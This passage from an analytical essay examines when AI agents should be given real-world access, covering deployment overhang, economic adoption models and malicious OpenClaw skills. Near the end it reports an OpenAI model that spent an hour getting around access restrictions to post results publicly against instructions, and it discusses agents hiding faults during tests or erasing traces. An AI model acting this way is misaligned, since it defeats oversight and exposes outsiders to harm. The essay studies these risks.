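The duration rose smoothly over those months, while Anthropic released new models. If better models had been the only cause, it should have jumped with each release. The researchers concluded that people were trusting the agent more and giving it more ambitious tasks, and that the product itself was improving. Models could handle more autonomy than they exercised in practice, which the researchers called a "deployment overhang".

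Other figures in the study support this. New users let Claude Code act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and by their 750th session they did so in over 40%. Among Anthropic's own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while people went from stepping in 5.4 times per session on average to 3.3. The study also cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete, half the time, tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic warns that this isn't directly comparable to the 45 minutes for Claude Code. METR's figure is how long a person would need, and Claude Code's is how long the agent ran.

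The evidence for a stock of unused capability is fairly good, though the smooth curve isn't conclusive. The curve is a seven-day average, which would slightly blur any jump, and the longest runs became somewhat shorter after mid-January. Anthropic suggests this happened because the number of users doubled by mid-February and people went back from hobby projects to more tightly defined work. Even so, better models alone don't easily explain the rise in automatic approval, and a user who approves every step is probably using less of the agent's ability than they could.

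The study doesn't show that people could safely use the whole stock. It measured how long agents worked and how often they succeeded, and an agent can succeed at its task while doing damage. The people who gave Claude Code the most freedom were its most experienced users. They interrupted it in about 9% of its stretches of work, compared with 5% for new users, so they were still supervising it in some way. Someone without that experience who gives an agent the same freedom may not notice when to step in.

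The reassuring figures about risk have a similar limit. In a sample of 998,481 actions by outside companies' agents, 80% came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, 73% seemed to have a person involved, and only 0.8% seemed irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 actions. These figures describe agents that people are holding back, so they would no longer apply if companies removed the restrictions to release the unused capability. A Claude model classified the actions and often labeled them as having human involvement when there was none, and the researchers couldn't always tell real actions from tests.

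The study also draws heavily on programming, which accounted for nearly half of the actions, while no other field accounted for more than a few per cent. Programmers can run code to see whether it works and restore the old version if it doesn't, but a legal letter or a bank transfer can't be tested and reversed in this way. So the evidence for unused capability comes mainly from the field where that capability is easiest to use safely.

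The stock also took effect gradually, whereas an overhang is supposed to take effect all at once. Claude Code's users could turn on automatic approval at any time, but most came to rely on it more only over hundreds of sessions. In a later report covering about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic says that the tool's users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it and that the share of GitHub projects with coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025. This growth is fast, but it is spread over months. The change can be more sudden when a vendor makes the decision for everyone, as with GPT-5's automatic model switcher.

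### The argument about computer chips

The older debate is about hardware overhang, the computing power that accumulates while AI development is paused and allows a sudden jump when the pause ends. Suppose governments banned the training of more capable models for five years while chip makers continued their work. When the ban ended, developers could train far larger models and might make five years of progress in one year.

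OpenAI used a version of this argument in its 2023 statement *Planning for AGI and beyond*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is its term for AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. Many at OpenAI thought it safest for AGI to arrive soon and then improve slowly, partly because an early arrival would leave "less of a compute overhang". A slower transition would give people more time to solve safety problems and adapt. OpenAI also said it wanted to release successively more powerful systems so that society could adjust in steps.

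One reader suspected that the argument was a rationalisation of what OpenAI wanted to do anyway. Another pointed out that Sam Altman, its chief executive, later tried to raise money for chip manufacturing, which would increase the supply of computing power that he was supposedly worried about. Others found the reasoning unclear. In 2023 the final training run of a large language model cost around $40 million, a tiny sum for a trillion-dollar technology company, so developers could have used far more computing power than they did. If AGI had arrived then, there would already have been a large overhang.

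OpenAI's tone has since changed. In September 2026 its chief scientist wrote that the situation "calls for extreme caution" and that OpenAI would hold back further scaling on its own if necessary. According to Fortune (2026), he also called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. This doesn't strictly contradict the 2023 statement, in which OpenAI expected that developers might need to slow down at critical moments. Going fast early and slowly later is the trade-off Christiano described, and it is worthwhile only if the later slowdown happens.

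*Against “argument from overhang risk”*, an essay written in 2023 and published later, distinguishes the claim that a pause would do more harm than good because of the overhang from the claim that a pause would help less than it first appears. People often confuse the two. In Christiano's terms, with v at 2, c above 0.5 supports the first claim, while c between 0 and 0.5 supports only the second. Many people who mention an overhang have evidence for the second claim at best.

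*Against "argument from overhang risk"* took a recent shortage of chips as a sign that a pause wouldn't lead to a sharp jump. A reply drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that if three new generations of chips came out during a three-year pause, each four times better than the last, a billion dollars would buy 64 times as much computing power at the end. That is a fast schedule, and it assumes that chip makers would keep improving their chips while some of their biggest customers weren't allowed to use them fully.

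### Looking for an overhang in history

Jeffrey Heninger tested the idea against other technologies in AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023). He examined several hundred graphs from a database of 135 performance curves, most of which track cost and production over time, and from 21 case studies of technological progress. He was looking for steady growth, a pause, and then rapid growth back to the old trend. An example counted only if something external, such as a war or a law, caused the pause, and an input that had kept improving in the meantime caused the catch-up.

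His closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War and didn't properly resume until 1963. Meanwhile, engineers developed jet engines for military aircraft, but private buyers couldn't easily get them until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record for the first time. The record then rose very quickly for two years, almost reached the old trend, and stalled again.

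Other candidates failed the test. Growth in optical fibre capacity paused and then recovered rapidly, but the cause was technical. The next generation of cables needed three improvements at once, where one had usually been enough. Prohibition banned alcohol in the United States from 1920 to 1933 while manufacturing in general improved, which made alcohol a promising candidate. Heninger found no usable data on production costs, but Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest a sudden fall in price.

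He suggested three reasons why catch-up growth is rare:

- Temporary restrictions tend to last. In 1974 American scientists halted experiments that combine DNA from different organisms, and after a conference the next year they replaced the halt with strict guidelines. Some have since been relaxed, but the rules are still tighter than before the halt.
- A ban drives away investors and skilled people, who may not come back when it ends.
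- A pause reduces demand for the input. AI developers are among the largest buyers of advanced chips, so chip makers would have less reason to improve them during a pause in AI.

Land speed records escaped the last of these problems because fast cars were a negligible part of the market for jet engines.

One commenter on the survey proposed the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as another example. The treaty largely stopped the construction of battleships, but aircraft kept improving. The United States had seven large aircraft carriers at the start of the Second World War and built 27 more by 1945, along with many small ones. Heninger found something like an overhang for the American navy and perhaps the Italian one, but not for the other great powers. He also found the data too unreliable to trust, and he thought that the size of a navy depends mostly on the international situation. Another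 commenter likewise attributed the American carrier construction to the war.

Most of the several hundred graphs in Heninger's survey show no pause imposed from outside. The relevant cases are those where somebody stopped a technology, an important input kept improving, and the restriction then ended. Heninger found one clear case, and progress did speed up afterwards. The survey is good evidence that the conditions for an overhang rarely occur together, but much weaker evidence about what happens when they do.

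### What if the improving input is the model?

In AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023), Zach Stein-Perlman argues that a limit on AI training leads to rapid progress later only if the limit ends suddenly or developers find a way around it, and if progress can then catch up to where it would have been rather than resume at its old pace. He expected something between full catch-up and the old pace. Full catch-up is unlikely because developers learn from each training run how to do the next one, and because successful AI products bring in money and staff for further progress.

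If people hold back agent infrastructure while developers improve models, the model takes the place of the chip or the jet engine.

| | Land speed records | Pause in AI training | Wait on agent infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stops | Attempts at the record | Larger training runs | New connections, payment methods and permissions |
| What keeps improving | Jet engines | Chips | Models |
| Who else pays for it | Air forces and airlines | Other chip buyers, a smaller market | Users of chatbots, coding tools and research tools |

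Heninger's point about demand is much weaker here. Model developers have plenty of customers who don't need an agent that can pay strangers or prove its identity to them. People use chatbots without that infrastructure, and a coding agent can do a great deal inside one company's own systems. Developers also use agents themselves. According to Fortune, OpenAI now gets over three days' worth of research from its agents for each day its own researchers put in. Waiting to build payment methods for agents would cost developers some revenue and might slow them a little, but they would still have strong reasons to keep developing models.

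Waiting on infrastructure is also less likely to drive away investors and staff. Investors would leave a technology that had stopped improving, but during this wait they would see better models every few months. Some would probably expect the first company to give those models access to shops and banks to make a fortune. The pressure to end the wait would grow the longer it lasted.

Heninger's observation that restrictions tend to last holds up better, though it depends on who is waiting. A law against payments by agents might well outlive its purpose, but an airline that has chosen not to accept agents can reverse that decision at any time. Thousands of airlines, shops and banks are unlikely to do so on the same day, so the release would probably be sudden for each of them but gradual for the economy as a whole. The main exception would be a payment network or browser maker that opened access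 for all its customers at once.

Even then, catching up would take work. Shops would have to connect their systems, staff would have to learn what to check, and insurers would have to decide what to cover. The slow pace of organisations, which Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise, limits how quickly unused capability can be put to use, just as it limits adoption in general. But strong models could shorten some of this work, since an agent that writes software well can write much of the code that connects it to other systems.

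Heninger's survey should therefore reassure people who want to pause AI training more than people who want to hold back agent infrastructure. Of his three reasons, only the persistence of restrictions clearly still applies, and mainly to restrictions that are law. A moderate risk remains, mostly in organisations that wait a long time and then open up all at once. In the ten-step example, a shop that accepts agents today might meet one that completes the plan 11% of the time, while a shop that waits might first meet one that completes it 82% of the time. Staff at the second shop wouldn't have seen the clumsy failures that could have exposed weak points.

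The opposite overhang, unused access, can build up if infrastructure advances while AI training is paused. A commenter on Heninger's survey imagined such a pause, during which people kept building around the permitted models. They would create app stores for small AI programs, common formats that let any model control any robot, and realistic simulations for testing. When the pause ended, a much stronger model could use all of it immediately, and the commenter expected very rapid, perhaps uncontrollable, progress.

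Stein-Perlman also points out that stopping deployment differs from stopping training. If developers keep training models but don't release them, they still learn how to make more powerful ones, while the public gets little chance to prepare. Waiting to build agent infrastructure has a similar weakness. A bank's fraud department would learn little about purchases by agents if agents weren't allowed to buy anything. Safety research could still continue, since developers can share unreleased models with researchers, and alarming demonstrations can partly prepare the public.

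For limits on training, he suggests a ceiling that rises gradually instead of one that ends on a fixed date. A payment network could do the same with agents by allowing purchases up to €20 at first and raising the limit only when it can catch and reverse bad purchases. The fraud department would then have some real cases to study, and agents would not gain access to everyone's money all at once. The network would have to lower the limit again whenever a stronger model replaced the old one, or the new model would start with the higher limit.

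## When does learning from real use justify building before safeguards are ready?

A payment network that starts agents on a €20 limit will lose some money to bad purchases, but people who want to build early think what its fraud department learns is worth the losses. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) quotes Sam Altman saying in a 2025 interview that the only way to address AI's risks appropriately is to "ship product and learn".

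Two economic models reach nearly opposite conclusions about when learning from real use justifies building before safeguards are ready, mainly because they make different assumptions about how people discover harms. Joshua Gans assumes that people discover harms by using AI, while Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman assume that people discover them as time passes, whether or not they use it. Both models are about adopting AI in general, but a bank that opens its accounts to agents is also adopting AI, so the reasoning applies fairly well.

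### Gans's model

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, models two periods and a planner, an imaginary government that decides for everybody and wants the best total result. In the first period, the planner chooses how widely to adopt AI, from x = 0 (not at all) to x = 1 (everywhere). Full adoption brings a benefit b in each period. With probability µ the AI is harmful, in which case full adoption also does damage d in each period. The damage is larger than the benefit, so nobody would knowingly adopt a harmful AI. The planner multiplies second-period results by a discount factor δ, so they count a little less.

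If the AI is harmful, a warning appears before the second period with probability x, the level of adoption, so full adoption always reveals the harm. A harmless AI never produces a warning. If no warning appears, the planner's estimate of the probability of harm falls from µ to µ(1 − x) / [µ(1 − x) + 1 − µ]. For example, if the planner starts at 40% and sees no warning after adopting AI halfway, the new estimate is 25%.

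Suppose, for illustration, that b = 1, d = 3 and δ = 0.9 in Gans's set-up. A planner who cannot learn would adopt AI if the expected benefit exceeds the expected damage (b > µd), which here means if µ is below 0.33.

### If people can withdraw the AI

Now suppose that the planner can learn from use, that anyone can stop using AI without loss, and that µ = 0.4, which is too high for a planner who can't learn. Full adoption loses 0.2 on average in the first period (1 − 0.4 × 3), but it also reveals whether the AI is harmful. With probability 0.6 the AI is harmless and brings another benefit of 1 in the second period, and with probability 0.4 the planner sees the warning and stops. The second period is therefore worth 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, and full adoption gains 0.34 overall.

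In general, full adoption is worthwhile if

b − µd + δ(1 − µ)b ≥ 0, or µ ≤ (1 + δ)b / (d + δb).

With these numbers, the threshold is 1.9 / 3.9, or about 0.49. Learning from use therefore justifies adoption when µ is between 0.33 and 0.49, even though the planner expects a loss in the first period.

The best choice is always to adopt across the whole economy or not at all. At µ = 0.4, a trial on less than a quarter of the economy that produced no warnings would still leave the estimate above 0.33, so the planner would stop anyway and the trial would have been wasted. Above a quarter, the value of the useful warnings from each further increase in adoption outweighs its downsides.

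The January 2024 draft prints the threshold with a minus sign, as (1 + δ)b / (d − δb), which would be about 0.90 here. This is almost certainly an error, because the draft's expression for the planner's payoff leads to a plus sign. With µ at 0.9, a full trial would lose about 1.6 on average. The abstract of the published version (Gans 2025, *Economic Policy*) gives the same general conclusion as the draft, that learning by doing usually favours faster adoption, and more so when people can reverse the adoption.

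### If they can't

In Gans's other case, whatever the planner adopts in the first period stays. A warning can still prevent further adoption, but it can't undo what exists. The planner then maximises

x(b − µd) + δ[(1 − µ)b − µ(1 − x)(d − b) − µx²(d − b)].

The first term is the expected result in the first period. The terms in brackets cover what can happen in the second. The AI may be harmless, and the planner adopts it everywhere. It may be harmful without a warning, and the planner adopts it everywhere by mistake. Or a warning may arrive, and the planner is stuck with the original share x. A larger first step makes the warning more likely but also leaves more damage behind when it comes, so the best choice can now lie in between:

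x = [b − µd + δµ(d − b)] / [2δµ(d − b)].

At µ = 0.30 this is 0.64 / 1.08, or about 59%. Full adoption is best only up to µ = b / [(1 + δ)d − δb], or about 0.21. As µ rises beyond that, the best first step shrinks, reaching about 41% at µ = 0.375. Its expected value is then zero, so at any higher µ the planner does better by never adopting AI.

| Prior probability of harm | No learning | Learning by doing, reversible | Learning by doing, irreversible |
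|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | Adopt fully | Adopt fully | Adopt fully |
| 0.30 | Adopt fully | Adopt fully | Adopt 59% |
| 0.35 | Don't adopt | Adopt fully | Adopt 46% |
| 0.40 | Don't adopt | Adopt fully | Don't adopt |
| 0.50 | Don't adopt | Don't adopt | Don't adopt |

The draft contains mistakes here too. Its formula for the best first step gives 77% at µ = 0.30, and its upper limit for adoption is 0.42, because it leaves out the comparison with never adopting.

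At µ = 0.40, the right choice is full deployment if people can withdraw the AI and none if they can't. A payment method for agents is reversible in Gans's sense only if the network can switch it off and users can do without it. The building-supplies company that moved its two clerks to other jobs is closer to the irreversible case, even if its software licence allows it to cancel at any time.

### What if a laboratory can find the harm?

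Gans contrasts learning by doing with what he calls lab learning, in which tests reveal a real harm with a fixed probability λ, however little people use AI. He compares planners who learn in each of these ways with a planner who can't learn. A planner is "optimistic" if they would adopt AI without learning (µ below b/d) and "pessimistic" if they wouldn't.

| Effect on first-period adoption | Reversible | Irreversible |
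|---|---|---|
| Learning by doing | Faster | Slower if optimistic, faster if pessimistic |
| Lab learning | No change | Slower if optimistic, no change if pessimistic |

Lab research produces results whether or not AI is adopted, so learning from it is never a reason to adopt sooner. If adoption is irreversible, lab research gives an optimistic planner a reason to wait for the results. Learning from real use can lead a pessimistic planner to adopt some AI even when adoption can't be undone, because otherwise the planner would never find out whether the AI was safe.

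The table doesn't show how good a laboratory has to be, but this can be calculated from the model. At µ = 0.35, a planner who waits for lab results gets an expected value of 0.9 × [0.65 − 0.7(1 − λ)], where λ is the share of real harms the laboratory catches. Full reversible adoption is worth 0.535, so a laboratory would have to catch about 92% of real harms to match it. Irreversible adoption is worth only 0.089 even at its best level of 46%, so a laboratory would have to catch only 21%. If people can't withdraw agent infrastructure, even rather poor tests could therefore be a better first step than real use. The model doesn't let a developer combine lab tests with real use, although this is possible in practice.

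Gans expects lab learning to work best where a product behaves the same way in tests and in the world, as medicines and building materials do. It works less well where people change their behaviour in response to the product. A new social media algorithm, for example, might look harmless at first but have broader effects after its release. Lab tests suit some of the risks from agents better than others. A developer can test in a simulated office whether an agent deletes the wrong files, but it is much harder to simulate how thousands of agents from different companies will bargain, or which frauds people will invent once agents handle money.

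Good safeguards make it more sensible to let agents act, but they also weaken the argument for rushing to find out what goes wrong. Suppose rollback cuts the damage from 3 to 2. A planner who can't learn would then adopt AI up to µ = 0.5, and one who learns from reversible use would adopt it up to about 0.66. But learning becomes less valuable, because its value comes from avoiding damage and there is now less damage to avoid. Gans therefore describes harm mitigation and faster adoption for the sake of learning as substitutes.

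### How much a small trial reveals

In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, a June 2024 opinion piece, Gans recommended small-scale experiments instead of a pause in AI development, to identify harms while people can still limit the damage. This doesn't quite follow from his model. In the model, a small experiment is never the best choice when adoption is reversible, because the chance of a warning grows only in proportion to use.

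Guerreiro and colleagues make a different assumption in their preprint, which is not yet peer-reviewed. In their model, a developer can release an AI system to a limited group of test users, and it learns more from the first users than from later ones. The chance of learning something is (users / κ)^α, where κ is the number of users needed to learn for certain and α is less than 1. For example, if κ is the whole population and α is 0.5, a test on 4% of people has a 20% chance of being informative.

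Under this assumption, the planner gives up less by being cautious. If the chance of a warning in Gans's irreversible case is the square root of x instead of x, the best first step at µ = 0.30 falls from 59% to about 41%, and the planner's expected result improves by about a fifth. The square-root assumption seems more realistic for many faults in agent software, where one wrong payment can be enough to expose a bug. But some problems appear only at scale, such as a malicious message that spreads from agent to agent, and a test with a few hundred users could miss them.

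Guerreiro and colleagues also consider who chooses the size of the trial. A developer feels only a small part of the harm to everyone else and may be more optimistic about it than the rest of society, so it releases its system to too many people. Making developers pay for the damage they cause would solve this if everybody agreed about the risks, but an optimistic developer doesn't expect to pay much. A tax could in principle correct for this optimism, but the regulator would have to know what the developer really believed, and developers would have a reason to feign pessimism to lower the tax. The rule that works in their model has two stages. The regulator first allows a full release or requires a limited test, then uses the results to allow a wider release or order a withdrawal.

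The model assumes that the second decision can still reverse the first. For agent infrastructure, the regulator would need the power to withdraw a payment method that some people already liked, and withdrawing it is politically harder than refusing to approve it.

### When warnings come with time

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, describe an economy with many sectors, each of which can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have seriously harmful uses, which they call a disaster, but nobody knows when this would happen. If it does, every sector using the new technology suffers damage, and some can't switch back to the old one.

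The conclusion depends mostly on two assumptions. The damage grows in proportion to the technology's capability, and the chance of discovering the problem in a given year doesn't depend on how many sectors use it. Each year in which no problem is discovered therefore lowers the estimated probability of disaster, however few sectors use the technology.

A sector should adopt the new technology once the extra output today exceeds the expected cost of getting stuck with it. If the technology suits all sectors equally well, the condition is

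N − O > µλη × [O / (ρ − g_O) + (h − 1)N / (ρ − g_N)].

N and O are the quality of the new and old technologies, and g_N and g_O are their yearly growth rates. The left side is the gain from using the new technology now. On the right, µ is the current probability that a disaster will ever happen, λ is its yearly rate of arrival if so, and η is the probability that the sector can't switch back. The terms in brackets are the losses from then on if the sector is stuck. It would lose the old technology's output, and it would keep the new technology's output but suffer damage of h times that output. The discount rate ρ converts these losses to present value.

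In their example, Acemoglu and Lensman assume an initial disaster probability of 20%. If a disaster is going to happen, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Half of the sectors that use the new technology can't switch back, and damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The discount rate is 4%, the old technology improves by 2% a year, and the new one starts out equally good. Full adoption should then take about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%.

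Solving the condition for individual sectors shows where the difference comes from.

| Damage as a multiple of the sector's output | Best year to adopt at 2.6% growth | Best year to adopt at 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 9 |
| 3 | 35 | 48 |
| 5 | 43 | 59 |

When a technology improves faster, the safest sectors should adopt it sooner, because it overtakes the old one sooner. Dangerous sectors should wait longer, because the damage it does there grows each year along with its capability, and a sector that cannot stop using it has to bear all of that damage. A stream of losses that starts at 1 a year has a present value of about 71 if it grows at 2.6% a year, and 500 if it grows at 3.8%. Faster growth also makes a short delay less harmful, since most of the technology's benefits then lie far in the future.

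These dates are unreliable as a forecast for AI because they depend heavily on the assumption that a disaster takes 20 years on average to become apparent. If the average were two years, the most dangerous sectors could adopt the slower-growing technology after about 12 years instead of 43. The dates also depend heavily on the gap between the discount rate and the growth rate, which is only 0.2 percentage points at 3.8% growth.

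The more durable result is that faster progress can be a reason for slower adoption, but only under certain conditions. Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster progress speeds up adoption if damage is smaller than the sector's output. According to an appendix to their 2023 working paper, it also does so if damage stays constant as the technology improves. They think, however, that many of the feared harms of generative AI grow with its capability.

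The harm an agent can do through an open permission also grows with its capability, as in the ten-step example. A strict spending limit partly prevents this. If an account can lose at most €20 a day, a more capable agent can't lose more than that through it, which weakens the argument for waiting. An agent with general access to a company's accounts and email has no such limit.

### A firm that pilots and waits

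A third model, based on one company's profits, supports a similar conclusion. In *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, Tewari (2026), a venture investor, considers a company that can deploy AI fully now, run a limited pilot, or wait. A pilot brings in no revenue, but staff learn things that a better AI model can't provide later, such as how to prepare data and check results. The pilot is better than waiting if those lessons are worth more than it costs.

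The case for full deployment depends on how much an installed system can benefit from later progress in AI. Suppose models improve from quality 1 to quality 3. A company whose installed system captures a quarter of that gain ends up with quality 1.5, while a company that waited could install quality 3. Faster progress can therefore make it wiser to pilot now and commit later.

In Tewari's terms, MCP and similar protocols increase the share of progress that a company captures, which favours deploying now. But a design that protects a company's investment this way can also increase its unused access, a harm that Tewari's model does not include.

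### Acemoglu and Lensman's sandbox

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, unregulated companies adopt the new technology too early because they ignore some of the damage they do to others. Suppose a company in the most dangerous sector counts damage of about 2.2 times its output when the true figure is 5 times. At 2.6% growth, it adopts the technology in about year 31 instead of year 43.

A separate tax for each sector would correct this, but a regulator may not know enough to set one. A single tax on all sectors can slow adoption but can't change the order in which sectors adopt. That is a problem if the most harmful uses are also the most profitable for companies. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore propose a "regulatory sandbox", in which sectors with potential damage below a certain level may adopt the technology whenever they like and the others have to wait until a set date.

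The proof that some sandbox is better than no regulation starts with a ban on the dangerous sectors that ends when the first of them would have adopted the technology anyway. This ban changes nothing. Extending it slightly stops a company whose gain from adopting barely covers the damage it takes into account. The true damage is larger, so society benefits from the delay. If the ban continued forever, however, society would eventually lose, because the estimated risk keeps falling while the technology keeps improving. The best end date is in between, when the harm the ban prevents in sectors that would still adopt too early equals the benefit it withholds from sectors that are ready.

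The argument holds only if a regulator can roughly rank uses by how much damage they could do. For agents, this seems feasible at the extremes, since reading a public timetable is clearly less dangerous than changing suppliers' bank details. Ranking is harder for general-purpose parts such as messaging between agents, which the same company may use for both tasks.

Regulators may also know less than the companies they regulate. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) models a developer that learns about its technology in private, while the regulator doesn't know how it learns. The paper works out which pattern of learning would be worst for society if the regulator relied on, say, a simple tax on research. In that pattern, the developer learns nothing at first, and then the absence of bad news leaves it just optimistic enough to continue. Hard limits on quantity protect against this weak optimism.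 For agent payments, the equivalent would be a cap on total spending that rises only after a review, whatever the developer says about its own tests.

### If weak agents give only part of the warning

Gans's model and Acemoglu and Lensman's model both assume that the warning is about the same technology people will go on to use. With agents, building early means that people learn from a weak agent and then face a stronger successor. Neither paper models this, but a small change to Gans's model can illustrate it.

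Suppose everyone adopts the weak agent, at µ = 0.4. If the technology is harmful, using the weak agent reveals this only with probability r, because the agent lacks the skill to cause some harms. The vendor then replaces the agent with a successor whose benefit is still 1 but whose damage is 9 instead of 3. The old agent is no longer available, so the planner can only accept the successor or stop.

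After a trial that reveals no harm, the probability of harm is 0.4(1 − r) / [0.4(1 − r) + 0.6]. Accepting the successor makes sense only if this is no higher than 1/9, which requires r to be at least about 0.81. The weak agent must therefore reveal more than four-fifths of the harms that matter before its clean record justifies giving its successor the same access. For the trial to also offset its first-period loss, r must be about 0.88.

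| Successor's damage (benefit of 1) | Share of harms the weak agent must reveal |
|---|---|
| 3 | 25% |
| 5 | 63% |
| 9 | 81% |
| 30 | 95% |

The result depends on the ratio of damage to benefit. If the successor were also three times as useful, the required share would fall back to 25%. People who want to build early can reasonably reply that stronger agents will be much more useful, and that a company can limit the successor's damage by reducing its permissions. The illustration also treats harm as a single yes-or-no fact, but a trial might expose the payment bugs and miss the fraud.

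Nobody knows the value of r for agents, and the evidence is mixed on whether lessons from weaker systems carry over to stronger ones. But the table shows why a year without serious incidents can justify keeping an agent without justifying an automatic upgrade.

The closest published model is about safety research, not real use. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan (not Joshua Gans) considers a leading AI company that divides its computing power among customers, work on stronger AI models and safety research. The safety research builds knowledge that protects against the dangers of later AI models, though some of it may lose value as the models improve. Later research then has an advantage because fewer changes follow it, but waiting for it leaves earlier models less protected.

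In Gan's example, a company limits both the monthly risk of catastrophe and its own delay. At full speed, it would take 18 months to get from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms top experts at almost everything, and the delay limit allows another 12 months. Without protection, the final model's risk would be about 57 times the limit. The company could halve that risk every 2.9 months by using all its computing power for safety research, so it would need to do this for at least 17.2 of its 30 months. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as the example assumes, the company couldn't stay within both limits. These numbers rest on the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan stresses that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. Waiting for safeguards and learning from weak agents have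 a similar weakness, since both depend on an unknown rate at which effort now produces protection later.

### Rivals and hidden faults

A shop or a bank that waits may lose customers to competitors that don't, a risk a single planner doesn't face. Tewari leaves out competition, and Gan's model includes a rival only as a deadline. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) includes a rival who catches up while the leading AI developer pauses. In its main scenario, the probability of a global catastrophe is 80% if everybody races, 29% if the leader pauses alone to work on safety, and 6.7% with a joint pause of 24 months. The leader can pause alone for at most 12 months before the rival overtakes it. These figures come from the model's assumptions and concern the development of very advanced AI, but it is plausible that for infrastructure too, waiting alone helps somewhat and waiting together helps more.

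A joint pause also becomes more fragile over time in that scenario. The time the rival needs to catch up falls from 12 months at the start to less than six after two years. A group of payment networks that agreed to hold back might have a similar problem. Models keep improving during the wait, so the longer it lasts, the more business the first network to break the agreement could attract.

Competition also affects who gets the lessons. Gans points out that countries can learn from one another's adoption, so each usually adopts too little, hoping that others will take the risk. Companies also have reason to keep what they learn private, because a bank that publishes its fraud cases helps its competitors and may worry its customers. The result could be a lot of early use but little shared learning, with society bearing the risks without getting all the lessons.

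The models also assume that harmful systems don't hide their faults. Ordinary software faults appear whether or not anyone is watching, but a capable agent might behave well when it detects a test or erase the traces of what it did. If harmful agents always hid their faults, r would be zero and the planner would learn nothing from seeing no faults. A fault-free trial could even be evidence of harm. Suppose a safe agent shows some minor fault in half of all trials, while a harmful one conceals every fault. After one trial with no faults, the probability of harm rises from 40% to about 57%.

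## What has releasing agents step by step revealed so far?

Gans's model shows when learning from real use is worth the downsides, but not how much people have learned from using agents. Some evidence about that has emerged since late 2025, as members of the public have used fairly weak agents, researchers have attacked such agents on live systems, and AI companies have lost control of much stronger ones during tests.

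### What iterative deployment means

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) set out a strategy of iterative deployment, which means releasing systems in steps so that developers and society learn from each before the next. The aim was to avoid situations where people have only one chance to get things right. OpenAI argued that it was hard to plan without real use because most expert predictions about AI had been wrong so far. Gradual release would let people, policymakers and institutions see the benefits and downsides for themselves, write regulations, and work out what they wanted from AI "while the stakes are relatively low". OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* adds that everyone affected by AI should have a significant say in how it develops.

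In the 2023 statement, OpenAI also said it would significantly change its plans if releasing models started doing too much to help malicious people, disrupt society or speed up an unsafe race. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* compared this to an oil company promising to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat.

By July 2026, OpenAI had released a model that can work by itself for very long periods, at first only for limited internal use under monitoring. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the model did things the company's evaluations hadn't predicted. In one case, it had instructions to post its results only on an internal channel, but the public benchmark it was working on asked for results on a public website. Earlier models had given up when they reached the restrictions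 on outside access, but this one spent an hour getting around them and then posted the results there.

OpenAI paused access to the model, turned the failures into new tests, and built a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging each action separately. When it replayed a small set of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity, so it restored limited access.

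This is a more cautious first step than a public release, but it serves a different purpose. OpenAI learns about the model's faults and adapts, while banks, courts and ordinary users learn nothing until OpenAI publishes something or releases the model. The main benefit that OpenAI described in 2023, giving society time to adjust, still depends on wider use.

Even internal release affected people outside the company. OpenAI quickly closed the public post, but other participants in the benchmark had already seen it, and six later record submissions cited it. The leaked idea was harmless and even useful, but a leaked password would have been just as hard to take back.

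### Who learns and who takes the risk?

The standing objection to iterative deployment is that developers learn from it while other people bear much of the risk. Unlike someone who installs an agent, the owner of a website it breaks into never chose to be involved. In a model by Guerreiro and colleagues, developers release their systems too widely, which is a reason to expect them to impose too much of this risk on others.

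In March 2025, Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, made a related criticism of OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, which describes safety as a science that learns from iterative deployment as well as theory. According to Fortune (2025), Brundage argued that the post subtly tips OpenAI towards releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of an immediate danger. Such a standard would give outsiders little protection, because that evidence may not appear until one of them is harmed.

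This argument against releasing systems in steps isn't decisive, because if a developer kept everything back and then released a much stronger system, outsiders would carry that risk too, with less warning. Still, the harm to other people counts against whatever developers learn from a release, and the lesson is more valuable if those people hear about it.

### OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an assistant that people install on their own computers and instruct through messaging apps such as Telegram. It has full access to the computer and can connect to email and payment accounts. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) calls it the most widely deployed personal agent of early 2026 and cites a count of more than 220,000 installations.

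Users can add "skills", extensions that other people upload to a marketplace called ClawHub. In early February 2026 the security company Koi checked 2,857 skills and found that 341 (about 12%) were malicious. The Hacker News (2026) reports that 335 of these told users to first install extra software, which was actually a program that steals data from Apple computers. By 16 February the marketplace had grown to over 10,700 skills, and Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026) reports that 824 were malicious, more than double the earlier number but a smaller share, at about 8%.

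Another security firm, Bitdefender, estimated that about 17% of the skills it analysed in the platform's first weeks were malicious, according to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. The exact share is uncertain because these firms sell protection against such attacks and didn't all examine the same skills, but they agree that criminals arrived within weeks.

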